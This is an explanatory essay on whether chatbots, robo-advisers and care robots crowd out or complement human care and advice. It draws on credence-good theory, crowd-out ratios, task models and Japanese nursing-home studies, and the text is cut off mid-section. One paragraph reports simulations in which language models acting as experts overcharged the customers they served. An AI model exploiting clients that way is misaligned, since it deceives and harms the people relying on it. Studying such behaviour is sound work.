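# Automated and human care and advice: when machines displace human effort and when they increase it

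## What crowding-out and complementarity mean, and how they are measured

Machines now do some of the caring and advising that people do for one another, paid or unpaid. Chatbots answer questions about rashes, debts and quarrels, software manages retirement savings, and robots lift nursing home residents or keep them company. These machines may reduce the amount of human help, because people who would have gone to a nurse, a broker or a daughter use the machine instead. Economists call this crowding-out, a term long used for the effect of government spending on private charity. Machines may also increase the amount of human help, by making each hour of it more useful or by referring clients who would never have asked for it, in which case machine and helper are complements.

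The same chatbot in the same clinic can count as crowding-out by one measure and as complementarity by another.

### What sets care and advice apart

Clients often cannot judge the quality of care or advice even after receiving it, whereas they can inspect a chair before buying it and judge a restaurant after one dinner. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the concept of a credence good to describe such services. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three things that can go wrong when a patient can observe only whether the problem has gone away. The patient may get a simple treatment when they need an elaborate one (undertreatment), get an elaborate treatment when they need a simple one (overtreatment), or get the simple treatment they need but be billed for an elaborate one (overcharging).

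Economists also use the term in a slightly different sense, for goods where the buyer knows what he wants but cannot tell whether he got it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck et al.) gives organic food as an example. Medical and financial advice mostly fit the version in which the client does not know what he needs, while care at a distance often fits the organic-food version. A son who pays someone to look after his mother in another city knows he wants attentive care for her but cannot see whether she gets it.

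This ignorance has measurable effects. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. They also cite an estimate that a 10% rise in surgeons per head brings about 3% more operations. The second figure matters for measuring crowding-out. If a chatbot takes fifteen patients a week away from a clinic and the doctors fill the empty slots by calling other patients back for check-ups, the number of visits stays the same even though fewer patients need one.

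The provider's effort is also hard to observe. An adviser can study a client's papers for an hour or glance at them for five minutes and write much the same letter. *Experts vs. Discounters* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2007) models this problem with experts whose diagnostic work is costly and invisible to the client, and who compete with cheaper sellers unable to diagnose at all. The difficulty remains when the expert is a machine. In simulations for *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), language models played both expert and customer under a rule that the expert had to solve the problem but could charge for any treatment. Every simulated customer went to the expert, and the experts overcharged unless the researchers had given them a dislike of unequal outcomes.

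Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, point out that philanthropy in the broad sense includes donated time, help to strangers and even help to one's own family. This help has no price and appears on no payroll, so employment statistics can show when a machine displaces a paid carer but not when it displaces an unpaid visit.

### The crowd-out ratio

Two services are substitutes if the greater use, quality or cheapness of one lowers the use of the other. They are complements if it raises the other's use or value. Crowding-out is a fall in human provision of a service that machine provision causes, and crowding-in is a rise with the same cause. The crowd-out ratio puts a number on either:

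crowd-out ratio = − (change in human service) ÷ (change in machine service)

The crowding-out ratio is the number of units of human service lost for each unit of machine service added, and it is negative when there is crowding-in. Health economists have long used a similar ratio. Cutler and Gruber (1995), in *Does Public Insurance Crowd Out Private Insurance?*, studied the expansion of Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, and estimated that the loss of private cover equalled 50% to 75% of the increase in Medicaid cover. *Public Insurance Expansions Crowd Out Private Health Insurance* (2007), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports a later estimate that for every 100 children who enrol in public insurance, 60 lose private insurance.

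A hypothetical clinic gives 100 human consultations a week, then adds a chatbot that gives 60. If human consultations fall to 85, the crowd-out ratio is the 15 human consultations lost divided by the 60 machine ones added, or 25%. Total consultations still rise from 100 to 145. If human consultations instead rise to 104, the ratio is −4 ÷ 60, or about −7%, and there is crowding-in.

The ratio is a net figure. A fall of 15 visits might come from 15 patients who used the chatbot and stayed at home, or from 25 who stayed at home (diversion) and 10 new ones whom the chatbot told to see a doctor (referral). The clinic's total is the same in both cases, but its work is different, and a change to the chatbot's advice on when to see a doctor could turn the second case into crowding-in.

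The unit of measurement matters just as much. Suppose the 100 original consultations lasted 15 minutes each, for a total of 25 hours of doctors' time. The chatbot settles the easy cases, so the 85 that remain are harder and take 18 minutes each, or 25.5 hours in total. Human consultations have fallen by 15%, but human hours have risen by 2%. There is crowding-out in visits but crowding-in in hours whenever those 85 visits average more than about 17 minutes 40 seconds. Visits can also rise while hours fall. If visits shorten to 14 minutes because patients arrive with their history already typed up, 104 visits take only 24.3 hours.

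Whether to count hours or visits depends on the question. Hours are the better unit for a health service worried about staffing, and visits are better for a patient who wants to see a doctor at all. Effort per case would be the most useful thing to know, but it is the hardest to measure, because an extra three minutes with a patient may reflect closer attention or time spent talking the patient out of something the chatbot suggested.

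A similar counting problem arose when American doctors began to answer patients' messages online, although they wrote the replies themselves, without machine advice. *E-visits may increase in-office appointments, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on research by Hessam Bavafa, Lorin Hitt and Christian Terwiesch, who followed more than 140,000 patients from 2008 to 2013. Where providers offered the service, office visits rose by 6%, which took up another 45 minutes a month, and the number of new patients fell by 15%. A count of visits shows an increase in human care but misses the decrease for people looking for a new doctor.

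### Tasks, workers, clients and markets

Whether a machine substitutes for or complements human work can also depend on the level of analysis. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. The kiosks substitute for human work in scanning groceries, but they are closer to a complement for the remaining employee, who now handles four tills' worth of customers. The shop has lost three jobs. Whether the industry loses jobs depends on how much more people buy when the price falls, and the same applies to hours of advice.

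In legal services, the picture depends on both the unit of measurement and the level at which results are aggregated. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, report that revenue at the largest law firms grew by 13% in 2025 while billable hours stayed nearly flat. Lower-priced firms saw stronger growth in demand. The largest firms therefore appear to be thriving alongside AI if measured by revenue, but hardly affected if measured by hours. Neither figure shows what AI caused, and a single figure for all lawyers would hide the movement of clients between firms.

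The crowd-out ratio also varies between clients. *His Name, Their Judgment* (2026) examines an AI persona built on a dead Chinese admissions adviser, whose service had been linked to packages priced at 11,999 and 17,999 yuan. The persona might supplement professional advice for one household and stand in for advice that another could not get. If a household could never have paid for the adviser, the ratio is zero however heavily the family uses the persona, because it displaces nothing. The average over all households therefore depends on who uses the persona, and the same product can have a higher ratio in a rich district than in a poor one.

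### Why a helper might cut back

When the helper is unpaid, prices and wages explain little, and help depends more on what the helper wants. The theory comes from the study of charity. In *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, Warr (1982) concluded that if the state taxes donors a little and gives the money to the people they already support, donors cut their gifts by exactly a dollar for every dollar transferred. The poor end up with no more than before, unless the transfers are large enough to reduce private gifts to zero.

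Suppose the children of an elderly woman want her to have ten hours of company a week, do not mind who provides it, and see no use in an eleventh hour. They visit for ten hours. When a companion robot supplies four hours, they cut their visits to six. Their mother still has ten hours of company, so the crowd-out ratio is 100%. Her total would rise only if the robot supplied more than ten hours, by which point the visits would have stopped.

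Economists call this motive pure altruism, meaning that the helper cares about the total help the other person receives and not about its source. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, called the model's predictions extreme and implausible, and added a second motive, the warm glow, which is the satisfaction of helping personally, apart from the good done. Children who enjoy their visits, or who would feel guilty without them, will not treat a robot's hour as a full replacement for their own. If the robot provided four hours, they might cut back from ten hours to eight, a crowding-out ratio of 50%, and their mother would have twelve hours of company.

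A helper has resources *w*, here free hours. She keeps *x* for herself and contributes *g*, so *x* + *g* = *w*. Others, here a machine, supply *M*, which makes the total *G* = *g* + *M*. If she is a pure altruist, her utility is *u*(*x*, *G*). Adding *M* to both sides of the first equation gives *x* + *G* = *w* + *M*, so she behaves as if the machine's hours were added to her own free time, and her preferred total depends only on *w* + *M*. If she also gets a warm glow from helping, her utility is *u*(*x*, *G*, *g*), and her own contribution counts twice, once as part of the total and once for itself.

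Pure altruism implies one-for-one displacement only if the helper pays for the addition, as Warr's taxed donors did. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014) separates this funded case from the unfunded one, in which somebody else pays. An unfunded addition makes even a pure altruist better off, and they will usually use part of the gain to raise the total amount of help, so their own help falls by less than the addition. The children with their fixed target of ten hours are a special case because they wanted no more help than that.

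Suppose the family has 20 free hours a week and the utility function 0.5 ln *x* + 0.4 ln *G* + 0.1 ln *g*, which Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues use as an illustration. A purely altruistic family has 0.5 ln *x* + 0.5 ln *G*. Without a robot, both families visit for ten hours. When the robot supplies four, they respond as follows, where "the family pays" means that they work four hours of overtime to afford the robot.

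| What the family values | Who pays for the robot | Hours of visits | Crowd-out ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total company only | The family | 6.0 | 100% |
| Total company and visiting itself | The family | 6.6 | 86% |
| Total company only | Someone else | 8.0 | 50% |
| Total company and visiting itself | Someone else | 8.5 | 37% |

In this example, who pays affects the result more than the warm glow does. Helpers don't pay for the help a free chatbot adds, so even a pure altruist with other things to do would produce incomplete crowding-out. Incomplete crowding-out by a free machine is therefore not evidence of a warm glow.

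Experiments have tried to measure the motive directly. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, put 108 students into groups of three and gave each student seven tokens to keep or pay into a common fund. In some groups, students first had to make a compulsory payment of two tokens, which pure altruists would offset in full by reducing their voluntary contributions. Including the compulsory payment, their contributions were 0.57 tokens higher than those in the untaxed groups, so they offset 1.43 of the 2 tokens, or 71.5%. Field studies of government grants had found far less displacement, between 5% and 28%. But a charity that wins a grant may also change its own fundraising, and researchers cannot separate that effect from donors' preferences using field data.

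Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues paired each participant with a child whose home had burned, and let the participant give money to buy the child books. Funded crowd-out was 97% when the experimenters gave little themselves and 82% when they gave a lot. The theory predicts this decline because another book matters less when the child already has more, so the pleasure of giving, or warm glow, counts for more at the margin. Still, warm glow was on average less than a twentieth as strong as altruism. It looks stronger in an experiment Andreoni and Payne describe, in which 57% of subjects gave even though each gift only displaced the experimenter's money and left the charity with the same sum.

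If the pattern carries over to care, the first hours of machine company should displace more visiting than later hours do. Whether it carries over is very uncertain, because these studies involve small sums of money and strangers, while people visit their mothers partly out of habit, duty and fear of disapproval from siblings.

A more basic objection is that adding *g* and *M* together to get *G* assumes that an hour with a robot and an hour with a daughter are the same good. That assumption is reasonable for charity, because a dollar from the state and a dollar from a neighbour buy the same soup, but it is doubtful for company. In *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, Warr (1983) proved a neutrality result of the same kind for a single good to which everyone affected already contributes, and noted that the proof does not extend directly to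 two or more such goods.

One fix is to count a machine hour as a fraction of a human hour. If the children think the robot's company is worth a quarter of their own, its four hours count as one, so they visit for nine hours instead of ten and the ratio is 25%. If they think it is worthless, they still visit for ten. The result depends on the children's opinion of the robot, not their mother's experience of it. The robot's company is a credence good to the children because they are away when it is supplied and can't judge its quality. If they overrate it, they will cut their visits too much without finding out.

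Even this correction leaves out complementarity. A machine that reminds the mother to take her pills or sets up the video call may make visits more pleasant and so lead the family to visit more often, which a fraction between zero and one cannot represent. Theory alone can't determine whether the machine increases or reduces visits, so we need evidence of what families do.

### Finding the cause

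Crowding-out is a causal claim. The clinic's 85 consultations are evidence of it only if there would have been 100 that week without the chatbot, and nobody observes what would have happened without it. Three research designs can help estimate that number.

In a randomised experiment, such as Andreoni's token game, chance decides who gets the machine. With enough participants, the two groups are otherwise alike, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the machine. Outside the laboratory, researchers often have to rely on assignment that is only close to random. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023) say their ideal experiment would give clients identical portfolios and randomly assign each client an automated or a human manager. Instead, they studied Vanguard, an investment firm that ran portfolios by algorithm and matched each client with a human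 adviser according to the advisers' workloads. Because the matching ignored how good an adviser was at keeping clients, they could treat it as nearly random.

Randomising patients within a clinic can give a misleading picture of crowding-out at the clinic as a whole. Suppose a clinic with a waiting list gives a chatbot to a random half of its patients. That half books fewer visits, and people on the waiting list, some of them from the other half, take the free slots. The comparison correctly shows crowding-out among the patients given the chatbot, but the doctors still see as many patients as before. Measuring the effect on the clinic requires randomising whole clinics, which is expensive and rarely done.

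Difference-in-differences compares the change at clinics that adopt the chatbot with the change at similar clinics that do not. Suppose human consultations fall from 100 to 85 at the adopting clinics and from 100 to 95 at the others, perhaps because the winter was mild. The chatbot then accounts for a fall of 10 rather than 15, and the crowd-out ratio is 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%. The method assumes that consultations at both sets of clinics would have changed in parallel without the chatbot. Researchers can check whether they did so before adoption, but not whether they would have continued to. The assumption fails if, for example, clinics buy the chatbot because their doctors are leaving, since human consultations there would have fallen more anyway.

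An instrumental variable addresses this problem. It is an outside influence that makes adoption more likely and has no other connection with the outcome. For example, a quirk in a budget rule might give some districts a subsidy for chatbots. If clinics in those districts average 12 more chatbot consultations a week than clinics elsewhere, and 3 fewer human ones, the crowd-out ratio is 3/12, or 25%. Clinics' own reasons for buying a chatbot don't bias this estimate, but it fails if the subsidy affects human consultations in another way, for instance if districts spend part of it on nurses. It also applies only to clinics whose decision the subsidy changed, not to those that would have bought a chatbot anyway or would never have bought one.

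A survey of users costs far less than any of these methods and is what most companies have, but it cannot show crowding-out by itself. Suppose 25 of the clinic's 60 chatbot users say that they would otherwise have seen a doctor. Taken at face value, that is a crowd-out ratio of 42%. But if the chatbot also referred 10 patients who would otherwise have stayed at home, the true figure is 25%, and if other patients took the vacant appointments, it may be zero. The survey misses those other patients because they are not chatbot users. Also, even honest answers about what users would have done without the chatbot are guesses.

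Comparing users with non-users is weak evidence of crowding-out. If people who talk to a companion chatbot see less of their friends, the chatbot may have displaced the friends, or people with few friends may have sought out a chatbot. Asking helpers about their reasons is also unreliable. Andreoni and Payne note that motives for giving other than concern for the result are hard to detect in surveys. A daughter who has cut her visits from ten hours to six may sincerely blame a busy spring, even if she cut them because a machine now helps.

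## How automating some tasks can raise or lower the demand for human work

Paid carers and advisers work as many hours as clients, insurers or the state will pay for, so their own motives matter less than costs and demand. Economists usually study costs and demand with a task model, which treats a service as a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. A doctor's visit includes taking a history, examining the patient, deciding what is wrong, explaining it and writing it up. Software that writes the notes takes one task away from the doctor and makes each visit cheaper to provide. If cheaper visits attract enough extra patients, doctors may work more hours than before.

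Automation can lower the demand for labour by moving tasks from people to machines, and raise it by making production cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call these the displacement effect and the productivity effect. They also describe a reinstatement effect, in which technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Checking a chatbot's answers might be one such task. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement lowered the demand for labour in the United States by 0.48% a year from 1947 to 1987, while reinstatement raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017 the figures were 0.70% and 0.35%, so new tasks made up for only half of the loss. They infer these estimates from labour's share of each industry's income and do not observe the tasks themselves.

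Bank tellers are the best-known case of automation without job losses. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, notes that American banks quadrupled their cash machines between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. The machines made branches cheaper to run. From 1988 to 2004, the average branch lost over a third of its tellers, but the number of urban branches rose by over 40%, and tellers spent more of their time selling loans and credit cards. The case is a good illustration but weak evidence, because deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches in those years, and nobody knows how many would have opened without the machines.

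### How much demand has to grow

Suppose a machine takes over a share *a* of the human work in each visit. Total human hours then rise only if the number of visits grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *a*). How much visits grow depends on how far the price falls and on the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, which is roughly the percentage rise in visits when the price falls by 1%. If *ε* is constant, a fall in price from *p* to *p′* multiplies visits by (*p*/*p′*)^*ε*. So human hours rise if

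*ε* > ln(1/(1 − *a*)) ÷ ln(*p*/*p′*)

If a machine takes over 40% of the work in each visit and the price falls by 35%, visits must grow by 67% to keep total human hours constant. That requires a price elasticity of demand of about 1.19, or ln(1/0.6) ÷ ln(1/0.65). With an elasticity of 1, visits would grow by 54% and human hours would fall by 8%, while an elasticity of 1.5 would increase visits by 91% and hours by 14%.

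The threshold is very sensitive to how much of the saving the provider passes on to the client. In each row below, the machine takes over 40% of the work and the client gets the whole saving.

| Labour's share of the old price | Cost of the machine, as a share of the old price | New price (old price = 1) | Elasticity needed for hours to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 5% | 0.65 | 1.19 |
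| 70% | 5% | 0.77 | 1.95 |
| 100% | 30% | 0.90 | 4.85 |

Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the usual rule that firms hire more people if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and fewer if it is below 1. This is exact only in the top row, where the machine is free and labour is the whole cost. A clinic also pays for rooms, drugs and insurance, so its price falls by a smaller percentage than the labour it needs per patient, and demand has to respond more strongly to price for hiring to rise.

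The bottom row is an example of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a so-so technology, which is good enough to replace people but hardly cheaper. Their example is automated customer service. They conclude that these technologies threaten employment more than highly productive ones, because so-so technologies create little extra demand to offset the tasks they take over. This holds if both kinds take over the same share of the work, but a highly productive technology will usually take over more.

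It's also easy to misjudge *a*, the share of the work that is automated. A chatbot that answers 40% of patients' questions probably removes less than 40% of the work, because it tends to answer the quick ones. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that a success rate on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. If the questions the chatbot answers had taken up only 20% of staff time, visits would need to grow by 25%, rather than 67%, to bring the staff's workload back to its original level.

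Demand for care and advice may not be elastic enough to keep human hours from falling. Tawil quotes Autor's view that demand for healthcare and education "appears almost limitless", but doubts that companies would become twice as litigious if lawyers cost half as much. Even if demand is elastic at today's prices, it may become less so as prices fall. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* starts from a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Human hours would then fall unless clients bought at least ten times as much of the service. If the price fell to 15% of its old level, the formula would require an elasticity of only 1.21, hardly more than in the 40% case. But elasticity would have to stay at 1.21 until patients were seeing the doctor ten times as often, and most people would stop needing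 more appointments well before then.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can hire AI workers as well as people. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity of demand was 1.5 and by 0.7 points when it was 4, although AI did about a third of the work in both cases. An elasticity above 1 was therefore not enough to protect workers in this simulation. In the low-elasticity case, 13.0 of the 21.6 lost jobs came from reduced hiring, so counting only layoffs would miss most of the losses.

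### When the price cannot fall

Patients and care home residents often don't pay the full price of their care, and an insurer or the state may fix the provider's fee. If automation lowers the cost of providing care but not the price clients pay, the savings won't attract more clients, however elastic demand is. If 40% of the work is automated and nothing else changes, human hours fall by 40%.

A queue of patients can keep automation from reducing doctors' hours. For example, a clinic might give 100 visits a week of 15 minutes each, which takes 25 hours of doctors' time. Automation then cuts each visit to 9 minutes. If at least 67 more patients a week want an appointment and could not get one before, the doctors still work 25 hours and now see 167 people. If only 30 more want one, the doctors' hours fall to 19.5. The hours stay at 25 only as long as the extra demand continues. A past backlog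 of 500 patients would last less than eight weeks at 67 extra visits a week, and the hours would fall after that. The insurer must also agree to pay for the extra visits, and it may refuse if the fee per visit is unchanged, because its bill would rise by two thirds.

Staffing rules can also keep hours up. If the law requires three hours of staff time per resident per day, a home that provides exactly three hours can't cut any, whatever machines it buys, and a home that provides three and a half can cut only half an hour. A staff shortage has a similar effect, because a machine may do work that the home could not find anyone to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this is one reason automation appears to have been better for workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where middle-aged production workers are scarce, than for workers in the United States. Nursing homes often face both staffing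 rules and shortages, so crowding-out may be weaker there than the task model alone would predict.

Providers that can't compete on price may compete on quality instead. A care home could use the staff time a machine saves for longer conversations with residents, hoping that their families will recommend it. But much of care is a credence good, meaning that buyers can't easily judge its quality even after receiving it, and families choose a home on what they can see. The home may therefore do better by cutting staff hours and spending the money on something visible, such as a new lobby.

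### When a better machine makes human work more valuable

Whether a provider keeps the human hours also depends on how much an extra hour adds to quality once a machine does the rest. In the simplest case, quality = machine + human. A better machine then doesn't change how much good human work adds, but a client who is satisfied with a certain total quality needs less human work.

In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) study a similar case in which the costs of people and machines add up. The organisation gives a whole task to whichever is cheapest after allowing for risk. People and machines share a task only if they cost the same or if some constraint, such as a minimum human share, forces a mixture. The fact that people and machines work side by side in a clinic therefore does not by itself show that they are complements.

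In other cases, quality depends on the machine's contribution multiplied by the human's. Suppose a machine picks a drug and a nurse persuades the patient to take it. The patient's chance of getting the right treatment is the machine's success rate times the nurse's. If the machine is right half the time, a nurse who improves from 60% to 90% raises the patient's chance from 30% to 45%. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the same improvement raises it from 54% to 81%. The better machine therefore increases the benefit of better nursing from 15 percentage points to 27.

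Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Michael Kremer introduced the model in 1993 for work in which one badly done task can ruin everything else. Autor uses it to explain why automating some tasks raises the value of doing the remaining ones well, though not necessarily the value of having a person do them. If another machine could persuade patients with probability 0.9 and the nurse with probability 0.6, the employer's gain from replacing the nurse also grows, from 15 percentage points to 27.

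*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to the model. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

If a financial adviser spends an hour on each client, divided equally among five tasks, and a machine takes over two of them, the other three get 20 minutes each instead of 12. If quality is proportional to time, as Imas assumes in his account of the model, each of the three improves by a factor of 1.67, and the product of their qualities rises by a factor of 4.63. The overall result improves as long as the machine does its two tasks at least 46% as well as the adviser did, because 0.46 × 0.46 × 4.63 is about 1. In general, if the machine takes *k* of *n* tasks, its minimum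 quality relative to the adviser's is ((*n* − *k*)/*n*)^((*n* − *k*)/*k*).

The quality required of the machine, less than half the adviser's, seems very low. It comes from assuming that quality rises in proportion to time. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the machine must be at least 68% as good as the adviser. If 12 minutes per task was already enough, the machine must be just as good. Eight more minutes with the doctor may help a patient with a frightening diagnosis a lot, but probably won't do much for a patient with an ear infection.

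Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation. They also criticise the popular exposure indices, which add up the share of a job's tasks that AI could do, for overstating displacement when tasks are complements. But someone has to decide to keep the freed time for the client. The adviser's firm could instead offer 36-minute meetings, with the same 12 minutes for each remaining task. It would then need enough new clients to fill the other 24 minutes, so the elasticity condition would apply again.

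Workers' gains from partial automation may not last. Imas argues that a firm has more reason to automate a task when few human tasks are left in the job, because it saves the whole wage only when it automates the last one. By this reasoning, an attendant who sits with a patient overnight and calls for help when needed is at more risk than a nurse with twenty duties. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may automate several tasks at once even when the technology improves gradually. An adviser's work could therefore become steadily more valuable until the firm automates it.

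### Which tasks can be separated

A machine that can do a task does not displace anyone if the task is hard to separate from the rest of the job. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly this separation is. Radiology is the usual example of a strong bundle, a job whose tasks are costly to separate. Radiologists read scans, but they also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that machines would displace them, but according to Princeton University's notes on a talk about this research, the specialty is among the best paid and is hiring at record levels.

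The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Willison (2025) quotes, knows of no identified task at which human radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists is growing. He suspects that the idea of a job as a bundle of tasks may be incomplete. He may be right, but the number may also be growing simply because hospitals are ordering more scans.

The difficulty of separating tasks can also favour machines. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps and shows that a firm may give AI a step that people do better if AI already does the steps on either side. For example, a nurse might summarise a patient's history better than software does. But if software already collects the history and fills in the referral form, it may be cheaper for the clinic to have software write the summary too than to bring in a nurse for that step.

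Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that bundling can also preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task.

### Who answers the hard questions

Many advice services divide their work by difficulty. On a telephone line, for example, a nurse answers the routine questions and passes the hard ones to a doctor, whose time is more expensive. Luis Garicano modelled organisations of this kind in 2000. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to the model and find that who benefits depends on whether the AI is autonomous. Autonomous AI, which can do routine work by itself, mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people. Non-autonomous AI, which can only advise a person, mainly benefits the least knowledgeable, according to a Princeton University seminar summary (2025).

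The hours worked on a hypothetical telephone line show why. The line receives 1,000 questions a week. Nurses spend 6 minutes on each question and solve 80% of them, and doctors spend 15 minutes on each of the other 200.

| Arrangement | Nurses' hours | Doctors' hours |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 100 | 50 |
| The machine answers callers itself and solves 80% | 0 | 50 |
| The machine advises the nurses, who now solve 95% | 100 | 12.5 |

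The autonomous machine replaces the nurses. If people then ask twice as many questions because the service is free and instant, the doctors' hours double from 50 to 100, so the machine complements the doctors' work. The machine that only advises increases the demand for nurses and reduces the demand for doctors, because nurses can now answer questions that used to need a doctor.

Doctors benefit from the machine's autonomy only while it leaves them enough questions to answer. If the autonomous machine solved 95% of questions, the doctors would have only 12.5 hours of work, and the number of questions would have to quadruple to bring them back to 50 hours. Licensing rules also limit what a machine may do autonomously in medicine, law and finance, so a safety rule that a nurse must approve every answer also affects whether nurses or doctors lose work.

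Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms how they would meet a lasting need for extra capacity, randomly describing the work as either standardised or complex. Managers who read about complex work were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced staff, though by less than their hiring of juniors. Rost and Stephany had predicted that they would expect to hire more experienced staff. These are stated intentions from manufacturing and information firms, not clinics, but they are consistent with AI taking over routine work without creating much extra demand for experts.

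Automation can move wages and employment in opposite directions. Gans describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on whether automation removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, fewer people can do the remaining work, so wages may rise while employment falls. If it takes over the hardest part, more people qualify, so employment may rise while wages fall. A machine that helps nurses with difficult questions could therefore create more nursing jobs at lower pay.

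### Does the human touch protect carers and advisers?

A popular argument is that carers' and advisers' jobs are safe because some of their tasks, such as comforting a patient or breaking bad news, need a human. On this view, demand will shift towards these tasks as machines take over the rest. This will happen only if clients value having a human do these tasks for its own sake, they or someone else will pay for it, and machines don't learn to supply the same thing.

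MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI's shortcomings* describes the most direct evidence, a study by Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon. They scored about 19,000 work tasks by how much they depend on empathy, presence, judgement, creativity and hope, and compared the scores with changes in American employment from 2016 to 2024. All five capabilities were associated with employment growth. Tasks that AI could automate were associated with job losses, and so were tasks that AI could help people do faster.

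But this is a correlation, and most of the period studied came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The link was strongest for hope, a category that includes vision and leadership, and next strongest for opinion and judgement. Loaiza mentions the many top-level managers in developed economies, so the finding may apply more to managers than to care assistants.

It also can't show that clients value a human as such. A client may prefer a human adviser because the human is more accurate, notices more or is easier to hold responsible. Those reasons disappear if a machine becomes as good and the law makes its owner liable. To test whether any preference remains, an experimenter could give clients identical advice and vary only whether they believe a person wrote it. A preference for a human as such seems likely for company, since a mother may value her son's visit partly because he gave up an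 afternoon for it. It seems less likely for tax advice, and someone with an embarrassing rash may prefer not to involve a human.

Clients who value a human carer may still not pay the extra cost. If an hour with a carer costs £30 and an hour with a machine costs £1, a client who thinks the carer is worth £10 more will choose the machine. The payer is also often an insurer or the state, which may care more about measurable health than about companionship.

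The price gap may widen too, because wages in care tend to follow wages elsewhere even if carers don't become more productive. But Autor observes that people spend more on services such as restaurant meals, haircare and personal fitness as they get richer, so automation in other industries could increase the demand for human care. He adds that this depends on people not switching too easily from services that technology doesn't make more productive to goods that it makes cheaper. For care, this condition comes close to assuming that a machine is a poor substitute for a carer, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

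Forecasts that machines will not supply the human part of a job have a poor record. In 2015 Autor called the obstacles to automating tasks that need flexibility, judgement and common sense "immense". Tawil reports that by March 2026 expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as equal to or better than professionals' work in 83% of comparisons on a test of common office tasks. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* includes "human necessity" as one of three measures for more than 900 occupations, and warns that further advances may change that measure.

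Coy points out in *May Your Job Be Messy* that nurses have another kind of protection from automation, because their thinking is hard to separate from their physical and social work. But the physical work protects them only because robots are still bad at it, since a patient who needs lifting out of bed may not mind whether a person or a machine does it.

Defenders of the argument can reply that if clients want a human as such, a machine can never satisfy them, because it is by definition not human. But the argument then depends entirely on a preference that may be rare or weak. If clients mainly want patience, warmth and someone who remembers what they said last week, a machine might satisfy them.

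## Robots and staff in nursing homes

Care work may be hard to automate because so much of it is physical, but robots already do some of that physical work in Japan. Japanese nursing homes are therefore among the most likely places to find robots replacing carers. The main studies find that homes with robots employ more people, although most of the extra staff are on flexible contracts and the studies count people rather than hours.

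*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses 857 Japanese nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. Of these, 26% had at least one robot. The government counts a device as a robot if it senses, decides and acts physically, so few of these machines look like people. Monitoring and communication robots were the most common, in 17% of homes. Most of them alert staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls, and a few keep residents company. Transfer aids, in 8% of homes, help staff move people from bed to wheelchair, and carers wear some of them. Mobility robots, in 5%, help residents walk, bathe or use the toilet.

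Japan promoted robots because its nursing homes could not find enough staff. Care work had about twice as many job openings per applicant as the Japanese average. It paid 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. Of the care workers who quit, 14% blamed lower back pain.

### Using subsidies to isolate the effect of robots

Homes with robots had 48 care workers on average, compared with 40 in homes without. But the homes with robots were also larger and more likely to have a human resources manager, so this difference doesn't show that robots increased staffing. The comparison could also understate robots' effect on staffing, if homes bought robots because they were short of staff.

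To get round this, the researchers used differences in robot subsidies between Japan's 47 prefectures. From 2015 the central government gave prefectures money to improve care, and some used part of it to subsidise robots, typically paying half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. For 2017, prefectures planned to subsidise between 0 and 1.16 robots per nursing home, with an average of 0.21 across the homes in the sample. The researchers used this planned number as their instrumental variable.

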